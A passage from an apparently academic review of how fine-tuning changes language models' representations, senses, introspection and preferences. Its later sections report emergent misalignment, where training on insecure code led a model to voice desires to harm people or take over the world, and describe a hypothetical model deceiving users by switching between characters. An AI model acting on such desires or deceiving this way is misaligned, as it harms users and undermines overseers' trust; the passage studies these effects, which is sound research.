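TuCo can underestimate the effect of fine-tuning, however, because it applies the base model's layers to activations that fine-tuning has already altered. If a small change in an early layer caused the unchanged later layers to produce a completely different answer, TuCo would attribute that answer almost entirely to pretraining. It also measures only the last token, so it would miss most of fine-tuning's effect in OLMo 2, where fine-tuning changed the activations for a negated statement and the base model's own layers could carry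 out the remaining computation. A low TuCo therefore shows that fine-tuning added little directly to the final activation, but the answer may still depend on fine-tuning.

### How far do small models and toy languages carry?

Across the comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning usually preserves much of what the base model represented, in a form the fine-tuned model can still use. The findings conflict on where the important changes occur, and Laubrock's results suggest that the location varies between tasks and even between models of similar size on the same task.

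All of these models are small by current standards. The largest in Laubrock's comparison has 12 billion weights, and he warns that the below-chance judgements might be weaker or absent in larger models. Li and colleagues found that attention patterns changed much less in their 7-billion-weight model than in their 1-billion-weight model. Post-training might disturb the representations of still larger models even less, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

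The artificial language shows that suppression and loss can have separate causes, which would be hard to demonstrate in ordinary text. But the main experiment only removed options the model had already learned. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model had to relearn parts of the hierarchy, which took much longer than the initial adjustment. Post-training does both, discouraging some answers and teaching new tasks, so we can't assume that an assistant's representations would begin to decay at the same point in training as those in the artificial language.

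The evidence on reinforcement learning is also limited. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues trained on single tasks. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, reinforcement learning added little to the changes in authorship judgements, but neither model was rewarded for those judgements. A long run that rewards a model for answering a particular kind of question correctly might change its representations of that subject much more.

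The strong form of claim C covers all fine-tuning, so a single counterexample refutes it, even in a small model. The altered encoding found in a model with 7 billion weights is such a counterexample. The weaker form, that post-training mostly changes the readout, is about what typically happens. Testing it would require the same stage-by-stage comparisons on the much larger models that people actually use, and developers would have to release the base and intermediate versions of those models.

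## Can fine-tuning give a language model senses?

A thermostat has a functional sense of temperature. Part of it changes with the room's current temperature, and this change turns the heating on or off. In general, a system has a sense of this kind if it uses an input channel whose states vary with the current state of something. A thermometer that isn't connected to the heating doesn't qualify, because the heating system doesn't use it. A record of last year's temperatures doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't change with the room's current temperature. A system can have a sense by this definition whether or not it experiences anything.

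By this definition, fine-tuning on text alone can't add a sense. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a million weather reports from Oslo. The model gets better at describing a typical January there, but its answer y depends only on the prompt x. If the present weather w doesn't affect the prompt, then

π(y | x, w) = π(y | x)

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities π, but this equation holds for every setting of the weights. The model can respond to rain in Oslo only if the rain affects x.

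A language model can have a sense without a camera. If a program writes the current reading of a rain gauge into every prompt, and the model uses it, the model has a sense of rain. A new sense therefore needs a connection that supplies current information, which somebody has to build. The model also has to be able to use that information, and training can often teach it to.

### Joining an image encoder to a language model

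An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, often one for each small patch. These vectors usually differ in length from a language model's token vectors, and the language model has never processed anything like them. Developers connect the two in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture into vectors v₁, …, vₙ.
2. A small component, the projector, converts each of them into a vector of the same length as a token vector. The simplest projector is linear: zᵢ = Wvᵢ + b.
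3. The software places z₁, …, zₙ before the vectors of the text, and the language model processes them all as if they were tokens.
4. The developer trains the projector on captioned pictures, minimising −log p(caption | z₁, …, zₙ). The gradient passes back through the language model to the projector, even if the language model's own weights stay fixed.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, showed that a language model can take pictures as input without any change to the model itself. Their system, Frozen, used a text-only model with 7 billion weights. They trained an image encoder from scratch, together with a linear projection, on about three million captioned pictures to turn each picture into two token-like vectors.

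A language model can guess many answers about a picture without seeing it, so the researchers also trained a "blind" version on blacked-out images. With four examples in the prompt, Frozen correctly answered 38.2% of questions about new pictures, and the blind version answered 33.3% correctly. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model as well, Frozen's score fell to 29.2%. They attribute this drop to the small number of captioned pictures compared with the amount of pretraining text.

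Frozen's encoder was trained to produce vectors that suited the language model, so its success is weak evidence that the two networks had anything in common before that training. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* by freezing the encoder too. They trained only a linear map from the encoder into the text-only model GPT-J, and compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language.

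| Image encoder | What it had trained on | Captions naming the right animal | Questions answered correctly after four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | – | – | 37.0% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | Images only | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 59% | 40.3% |

BEIT is the most informative case because it never trained on words. The captions based on its vectors usually named the wrong animal, but typically a close relative of the right one, about as close as in the mistakes made with CLIP. A linear map can stretch and rotate a space but can't rearrange it freely, so its partial success suggests that GPT-J had already learned from text roughly which animals are alike, and that its arrangement of them partly matches how they look.

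The match was coarse, though. With BEIT, the system answered questions worse than the blind model, and even with CLIP it scored only about three points higher than the blind model.

The captions also tie words to particular inputs, providing a fixed reference point that GPT-3 did not get from text alone in the rotated worlds. If a developer swapped "red" and "green" in every caption, the resulting system would presumably call ripe tomatoes green.

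### What a frozen model of 743 billion weights can see

Developers now usually train the encoder and the language model together. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested the older method on a much larger language model. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion weights, and trained only a projector with 50 million.

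On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with images, the system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. A version built on the newer GLM-5.3 lost 21 points when the researchers added heavy noise to the images and 17 points when they made the images extremely bright. The answers varied with the state of the image, as the definition of a sense requires. But a stored photograph shows a past scene, so the system would need a live camera to sense what is in front of it now.

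The new sense helped with some tasks but not others. Images raised accuracy by 24 points on questions about the relative positions of objects. They raised it by less than 2 points on questions that require comparing several images, perhaps because the projector had trained only on single images. The system did 14 points worse with the image than without it when judging which surfaces reflect more light.

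Lee and colleagues also investigated which part of the system recognizes what is in an image. On a picture of a dog on grass, a simple method that reads every layer in terms of the final layer's vocabulary detected "dog" only in the middle layers, which would suggest that the language model identified it there. But the Jacobian lens, which takes the remaining layers into account, detected it from layer 12 of 78. A probe on the projector's output already separated objects from background with an AUC of 0.96, and the language model's layers added at most 0.03. The visual components therefore supply much of the content, and the language model mostly translates it into its own representations. This makes good performance with a frozen language model weaker evidence that the model learned to see from training on text.

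The projector gave GLM-5.2 vision without changing its weights, so the model computes the same activations as before for any prompt without an image. But the projector's first training stage used answers without any written reasoning, and the resulting image vectors also made the model answer without reasoning first.

### Visual knowledge without vision

Text can still teach a model a lot that helps once it receives visual input. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on different kinds of text, then gave each the same visual training. In one experiment, they trained 16 models with 3 billion weights, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The models that later did best on vision-centred tasks had been pretrained on either text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or text rich in visual description, such as writing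 about art and food.

More reasoning text kept improving visual reasoning. A small amount of text describing visual things was also important, but adding more soon made little difference. Perceiving details depended more on the image encoder and the visual training. Unlike the experiments with frozen models, this one also fine-tuned the language models on images, so its scores measure how well text prepares a model for vision rather than what the model could do before that fine-tuning.

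A prompt can bring out some of this knowledge without further training. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene. They averaged each model's activations over the text it wrote, and measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between these averages and an image model's representations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Asking the largest model to "see" increased this overlap, and asking it to "hear" increased the overlap with an audio model instead.

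The effect came from the relevant details the model wrote. The model normally responded to the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" by writing about Thailand and neighbouring countries. When asked to see the dish, it described fried rice, omelette and sauce. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the overlap. Asking the model to imagine the scene also slightly raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about captioned pictures, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

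Despite the paper's title, this isn't perception in the functional sense. If somebody replaced the omelette in the photograph with a boiled egg but left the caption alone, the model would still describe an omelette.

### Learning how people rate their senses

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to bring a model closer to human sensory experience by fine-tuning it on people's ratings of words. Their main source was a dataset in which people rated nearly 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on 11 scales. Six scales cover the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five cover actions performed with different body parts. For example, people rated how strongly they experience an apple by sight.

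The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to predict these ratings for 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They treated each word's 11 ratings as a vector and computed the distance between every pair of words, once from the model's ratings and once from people's. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.72 afterwards. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for the English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of words and their ratings.

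Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge hardly helped. The average score for how closely the model's ratings of each word matched people's stayed at 0.16, compared with 0.41 after training on English ratings. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the task, since choosing a letter doesn't teach a model how to use a scale from 0 to 5. But there were also far fewer training examples, about 800 questions compared with 25,938 ratings, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

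Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations, but they use "representations" to mean the ratings in its output, and they did not examine its activations. Fine-tuning may have changed only how the model turns its internal representations into ratings, which fits the weak transfer between tasks.

Even a model whose ratings matched human ratings perfectly would not have senses, because it would rate "apple" the same whether or not there was an apple on the table. Similarly, a person who has never been able to smell could learn from such ratings that coffee has a strong smell, but would still not be able to smell a pot burning in the kitchen.

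### Tools and checked answers

With tools, a language model can use its text input as a sense. When a coding assistant runs a program, the error message depends on the files on the computer at that moment. If a colleague has just deleted one, the message changes, and so does the assistant's next step. A model that can already read error messages needs no fine-tuning for this, although training can teach a model when to use a tool and how to act on the result.

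Like other senses, tools can mislead, as the simulated web search did in some of the experiments on implanted beliefs.

Feedback during training is a different kind of contact with the world. If a developer rewards a model for correct forecasts of tomorrow's rain, the rain affects the weights, which matters to some theories of referential grounding. But once training ends, the model can't detect rain unless something still supplies it with current information, such as readings from a rain gauge, and the same weights could run in a system with or without one.

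Training on checked answers can also improve how a model uses an input channel it already has. In their second training stage, Lee and colleagues showed the system 16,384 mathematics problems as pictures, with a text prompt that only asked it to solve the problem in the image. Half of the reward depended on the final answer, so the system had to read the picture to earn that half reliably. The other half depended on reasoning in the right format. This stage restored the reasoning that the first stage had suppressed. The feedback was less direct than a rain gauge would be, because other AI models supplied the reference answers and judged whether the system's answers matched them.

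### Can a model detect its own states?

A sense can also be directed inward, as when people notice that they are hungry. Every layer of a language model uses activations from earlier layers, so by a loose reading of the definition, every language model constantly senses its own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also requires the model to describe its state accurately. The description must depend on that state through an internal route, rather than on the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state as its own before describing it.

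To test this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He added the resulting vector to the model's activations while telling it that researchers might inject a thought and asking whether it detected one.

At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Several controls make trivial explanations less likely:

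- The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred it from its own words.
- The same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no".
- When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported an injection in 18% of trials. It therefore wasn't claiming to detect one just to be able to talk about the concept.

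These results are good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but the model failed much more often than it succeeded. After an injection of "ocean", it once denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments only indirectly test the last requirement, that the model internally records the state as its own.

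### What training adds to these reports

The base models that Lindsey tested couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability to one stage of post-training, DPO. It studied OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still reported injections that hadn't happened, and these false reports nearly disappeared only after DPO.

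The researchers then repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs of answers. After DPO, the rate of correct detections was 14 points higher than the rate of false reports, but it was 14 points lower after training that only imitated the preferred answers. The subject of the pairs mattered little, so the improvement seems to have come from the contrast between good and bad answers.

Researchers found many features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that respond to unusual activations and suppress a later group of features that promotes the answer "No". Resetting this later group to the values it has without an injection cut the model's rate of detecting injections from 39.5% to 10.1%. The later features showed this suppression only weakly in the base model, so post-training appears to have built part of the mechanism.

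Much smaller changes can then make the reports far more frequent. Training a single vector that is always added at one layer raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts outside the training set, with no false reports. The researchers think the vector mainly made the model more likely to report what it already detected. A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The model reported only 0.3% of the injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false reports rose by 0.6 percentage points. Its middle layers contained signs of detection even when its output denied noticing anything.

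Fine-tuning a model specifically for this task works even better. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) reached 95.5% detection with no false reports, and their model named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't trained on. The fine-tuned model also became worse at refusing harmful requests.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. The paper also questions what accurate detection consists of, since a model might react to an irregularity in its processing without representing it as a state of its own. A car's oil warning light reacts to low oil pressure in this way. By the functional definition, the light gives the car a sense of its oil pressure, and a model that detects injections likewise has a narrow inner sense. Neither case shows the richer self-knowledge usually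 meant by introspection, and a model that detects injected vectors may still be wrong about why it gave an ordinary answer.

### Representations a model can put into words

An inner sense would be more useful if it covered the states a model reasons with in normal use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states with the Jacobian lens, which they developed. For each layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

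J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

which estimates how a small change to an activation at that layer would affect the final activations at the same and later positions. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so the lens picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, even if the model doesn't say it in the present context.

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, models still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, so the representations contribute to the model's thinking as well as its speech. The lens is only approximate, since its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers and its basic form covers only single-token concepts. A model also doesn't necessarily notice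 every state it could put into words. For example, "halfway" may help the model count without the model representing that it has this thought.

Post-training changes what these representations contain. While the model was still reading a user's message, the lens showed more of the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, after post-training than in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the contents deliberately. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. The lens then showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in the uninterrupted cases, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

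This is further evidence against the strong form of claim C, because training on what a model would say in one situation changed the representations that guided it in another. The training gave the model new content to reason with. But Gurnee and colleagues' test measured behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether the model became better at detecting its own states.

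## Does fine-tuning give a model preferences or a utility function?

Suppose an assistant model writes, "I'd rather help with the poem than with the tax return." It could state this preference just by imitating similar sentences in its training data. It might also consistently choose the poem, however the offer is worded and whatever order the options come in. It might have an internal state that causes those choices, such as an activation that represents how good each task is and that later layers use to pick one. A utility function might also summarise the choices by assigning a number to each outcome, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

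Each of these can occur without some of the others. A salesman may tell every customer that he loves a product he would never buy. A river always takes the steeper of two channels, and a table of slopes would predict its course, but nothing in the river represents one channel as better.

The reward in reinforcement learning differs from a model's preferences or utility function because it only guides how training changes the weights. A model that earned high rewards may have learned to seek them, to follow a rule that happened to earn them, or just to write in a certain style. The Bayesian formula for reward training gives the best output distribution for a reward, but it doesn't require the model to represent that reward.

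### Predicting agents without being one

Many researchers think of a base model as a simulator, which has no goals of its own but can imitate agents that have them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters. To continue a story in which a landlord and a tenant argue about rent, a model has to track what each wants. It can write both parts without favouring either, and both sets of goals disappear when the story moves on to other people. A better predictor doesn't necessarily simulate more capable agents, because predicting a beginner's chess moves well means predicting the blunders.

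The way pretraining works supports this view. Every prediction gets its own loss immediately, and the correct next token is already fixed. A model can't make the next page of a novel easier to predict by influencing the plot, because the author has already written it. By contrast, a program that learns a long video game only from the final score must learn to take thousands of steps that earn no immediate reward, such as fetching a key. That kind of training encourages a system to act for the sake of later outcomes, while pretraining does little to encourage this.

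This makes goals in a base model unlikely but doesn't rule them out, since a system can acquire abilities that its training didn't directly reward. The argument is weaker for assistants, because when a developer rewards complete answers or long tasks with tools, training reinforces early tokens partly for what they lead to.

### Is a model only outputting probabilities?

A sceptic may object that even an assistant only outputs probabilities for the next token. Other software draws a token, adds it to the text and carries out any commands the text contains. On this view, there is no reason to attribute preferences to the model.

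The description is accurate, but we can describe any system by its outputs. A human brain only sends signals to muscles and glands, and nobody concludes from this that people want nothing. This reply rebuts the argument that models lack preferences, but it would work equally well for a pocket calculator, so it isn't evidence that models have them.

A better sceptical argument is that a model's choice may involve very little processing. If a user asks for a dangerous recipe, the first word of the answer, such as "Sorry" or "Here", largely determines whether the model will help. The model computes that word in a single pass through its layers, whereas a person might wonder who is asking, imagine the consequences and change her mind. But models that reason in writing before they answer have many passes to weigh a request, and an animal can prefer one food to another without deliberating. The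 argument therefore counts more against humanlike deliberation than against preferences of any kind.

Utility functions are also too easy to attribute. Any system maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. This function explains nothing, because we have to observe every choice before we can write it down. A utility function is informative only if fitting it to some choices lets us predict others.

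### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. Their default method samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

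A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers gave each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μx and standard deviation σx. This is called a Thurstonian model, and it predicts that the language model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that $5,000 has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the parrot has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The probability is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79, so the model should choose the money in about 16 of 20 answers.

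Some patterns of choice don't fit any utilities. Suppose a model chooses the parrot over a mug, the mug over a book, and the book over the parrot, each 80% of the time. The formula gives an outcome a probability above one half only if it has the higher mean. So the parrot's mean would have to be higher than the mug's, the mug's higher than the book's, and the book's higher than the parrot's. That is impossible, so any fit must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

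Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and these correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fit. When fitted to a program that answered at random, the utilities were right in 50.3% of pairs. The GPT-4o fit therefore passes the test of predicting new choices from old ones, and it uses only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome.

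Larger models were more coherent. The accuracy of the fit correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Cycles like the one above became rarer, and the researchers put the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models. However, they report a log-probability of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles consistently. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has a utility of 0, then an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.4. More capable models followed this rule more closely. A linear probe that predicted the fitted utilities from a model's activations did little better than chance in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities themselves in one with 70 billion.

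### What a coherent set of answers can hide

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Randomness, Not Representation*, a paper on tests of models' cultural values, that the format of the questions strongly affects the results. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning for research on preferences in general in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

Coherent forced choices are not enough to show that a model evaluates the outcomes. A model that is indifferent between a parrot and a mug must still pick one. Suppose it always picks the longer description. Its choices would contain no cycles, and a utility function based on length would predict them perfectly, although the model would attach no value to parrots or mugs. The test with gambles helps because choices based on length would probably not follow the probabilities.

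Averaging over the two orders can also hide the effect of position. One model might choose the parrot every time it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Another might choose it 80% of the time in either position. Both averages are 80%, so the two models would look the same in the fitted utilities, even though the first model's answer depends heavily on the order of the options.

The choices can also conflict with what a model says about its preferences. When asked directly, models deny valuing some people's lives more than others'. But according to Mazeika and colleagues, the models' forced choices imply, for example, that they would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. This is a good reason to distinguish stated preferences from choices. It is less clear which would predict a model's real decisions, because an exchange rate calculated from hypothetical questions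 could depend heavily on how the questions are formatted.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. Larger models did so more often, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 36.6%, so its fitted utilities predicted its answers to open questions poorly.

Gilg and colleagues brought the method closer to real decisions by having models choose which of two tasks to complete. Their 6,000 tasks came from five collections and included mathematics problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. When they refitted the utilities for Google's Gemma 3 27B with one collection left out at a time, the new values correlated with the original ones at 0.93 to 0.99. A task's utility therefore depended little on which other tasks were in the comparison. This result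 doesn't answer the objection about format, because the format stayed the same.

### Retraining utilities toward a citizens' assembly

If fine-tuning can change a model's choices, a developer might be able to give it a chosen set of utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tried to match a model's utilities to those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates on public questions. They simulated the assembly by having a language model play citizens whose profiles came from US census data, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the assembly's distribution of answers.

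The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its views on US policy also moved away from the left-leaning cluster that most of the other models formed. The new utilities predicted its answers to the open questions slightly less well than the old ones had (30.0%, down from 36.6%).

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can shift a broad set of choices in a chosen direction, though the model already agreed with the assembly on most questions. That initial agreement makes it weaker evidence for claim B, that fine-tuning can set a model's knowledge to anything. We also can't tell from the choices alone whether training changed how the model evaluates outcomes or only how it turns those evaluations into an answer.

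### An internal direction for preference

To find an internal cause of a model's choices, researchers need to separate evaluation from description. A model may represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. If a model usually prefers mathematics to advertising, a probe could predict its choices just by detecting the subject of each task, rather than the model's evaluation of it.

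Gilg and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the utilities of tasks from the activations of Gemma and the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. The predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of training. A probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of text did worse.

They then kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, and gave the model text in which an assistant had carried out each request. Under Gemma's normal settings, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The probe on the text encoder scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases,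 so the content of the text doesn't easily explain the reversal.

Gilg and colleagues used steering to test whether the probe's direction affects a model's choices. They added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and reversing the signs lowered this to about 1%. A random direction had no effect. Similar steering didn't work on Qwen. Gemma therefore has an internal state that tracks and can control its choices, while for Qwen they have shown only that the state tracks them.

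The direction also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. A probe for what the model treats as correct might therefore partly detect what it favours, and vice versa.

If a prompt can reverse a model's preferences, its weights don't determine a single utility function. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the normal assistant. The probe for the assistant still predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, so the two characters appear to share part of the mechanism. But each needs a separate utility function to summarise how the model behaves in that role.

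It is less clear whether characters created by fine-tuning also share this mechanism. Probes transferred between fine-tuned characters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But in a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist, probes barely transferred to or from the normal assistant. Fine-tuning may have given the sadist a different representation of preference, which would count against the strong form of claim C, that fine-tuning changes only the readout. Or the sadist may represent the same evaluations along a different direction. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict.

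### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's apparent goals by accident. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also led it to express desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training examples didn't mention such desires.

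Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would write the training text. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person in general.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 98% to the assistant being honest and 2% to its being malicious. An honest assistant would insert a security hole without being asked in 0.1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one such program, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

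0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security lesson, and both kinds of assistant were equally likely to comply. The probability would stay at 2%. These numbers are invented, but experimental results match the prediction. When researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code and trained a model on the same programs, it did not become broadly misaligned. Context also changed what a model learned from the same behaviour when researchers told it to pretend that a false claim was true.

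In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal cause of emergent misalignment by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active on only a few texts. The feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was one they called a toxic persona feature. Marks and colleagues report that strengthening this feature made GPT-4o behave worse and weakening it made the model behave better. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

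A model's text about taking over the world only states a preference, but the experiments with this feature also identify an internal state that affects behaviour well outside the training task. Fine-tuning apparently made an existing representation more active instead of creating a new malicious one. Further fine-tuning on only a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

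### Does post-training select a character?

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to post-training as a whole. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The preferences that users encounter belong to the Assistant, roughly as Hamlet's wishes belong to Hamlet.

Representations of character traits appear early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B at 17 stages of pretraining. At each stage, the researchers had the model write about characters with and without a trait such as evil, and used the activations to make a steering vector for the trait. They could extract effective vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, although humour took much longer than evil to emerge. The earliest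 vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training therefore didn't have to build these traits from scratch, though a trait such as rudeness is not a ranking of outcomes.

Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on their post-trained versions, although post-training changes how the representations are arranged.

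Other studies find information about human preferences inside language models. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode which of two answers people would prefer. But this information may be limited. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) first reported that a linear probe identified the preferred answer in 84.5% of pairs, but lowered this to about 61% in a revised version. A model may also encode people's preferences without sharing them.

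In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up some of the characters' traits. This supports the view that a model represents the Assistant partly the way it represents people in its training data.

But a character that a model learns in pretraining may have little effect on its behaviour until post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil chosen values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

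### Preferences outside the character's own words

If post-training only selected a character, the new preferences should affect what that character says and little else. Marks and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue text written from the user's side of a conversation. In one example, the user promises to flip a coin. Claude will calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, where the model has to continue it.

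A predictor with no stake in the outcome should give heads and tails about equal probability. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held on average over 50 versions, which paired five tasks that Claude prefers with five it avoids and swapped which side of the coin went with which task. The base model usually gave each side about a 50% probability.

This is the most direct evidence here that post-training adds a preference, because it compares the same model before and after. It also shows the preference influencing a prediction about a coin, which the Assistant doesn't control. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations: the underlying model may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, it may now expect events to go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. The last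 two don't require the underlying model to have goals of its own.

It is an open question whether anything besides the character can have goals. Marks and colleagues describe how a model might mislead users even though none of its characters lies. Suppose a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could answer most questions as Alice, a character who knows about events up to 2025, but answer questions about those Olympics as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob would be honest when he said he didn't know. The deception would come from the mechanism that chooses between the characters, and studying either character's preferences would not reveal it.

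### Do preferences spread further than beliefs?

A preference should affect decisions in situations that the training didn't cover. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this by fine-tuning models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The training's effect weakened as the test questions moved further from the training topics, but the training still changed the models' behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias.

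In the other, they used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to implant claims about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on separate tasks. They conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted through documents.

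Decision theory offers one possible reason. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

where the sum covers its possible outcomes o. A new belief changes the probabilities P, while a new preference changes the utilities U. A model that has learned that factory farms cause more suffering than it previously estimated will recommend different recipes only if it gives some weight to animal suffering. A model that comes to value animals more might change its recommendations without learning any new facts.

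The experiment can't establish this explanation, because the two kinds of training also differed in topic and format. The political training used conversations, which are much closer to how people use an assistant, while the other training used documents. And in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, implanted beliefs did affect practical tasks that depended on the false claim. To separate the effects of preference and format, researchers would have to teach beliefs and preferences about the same subject in both formats.

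### Choices, causes and summaries

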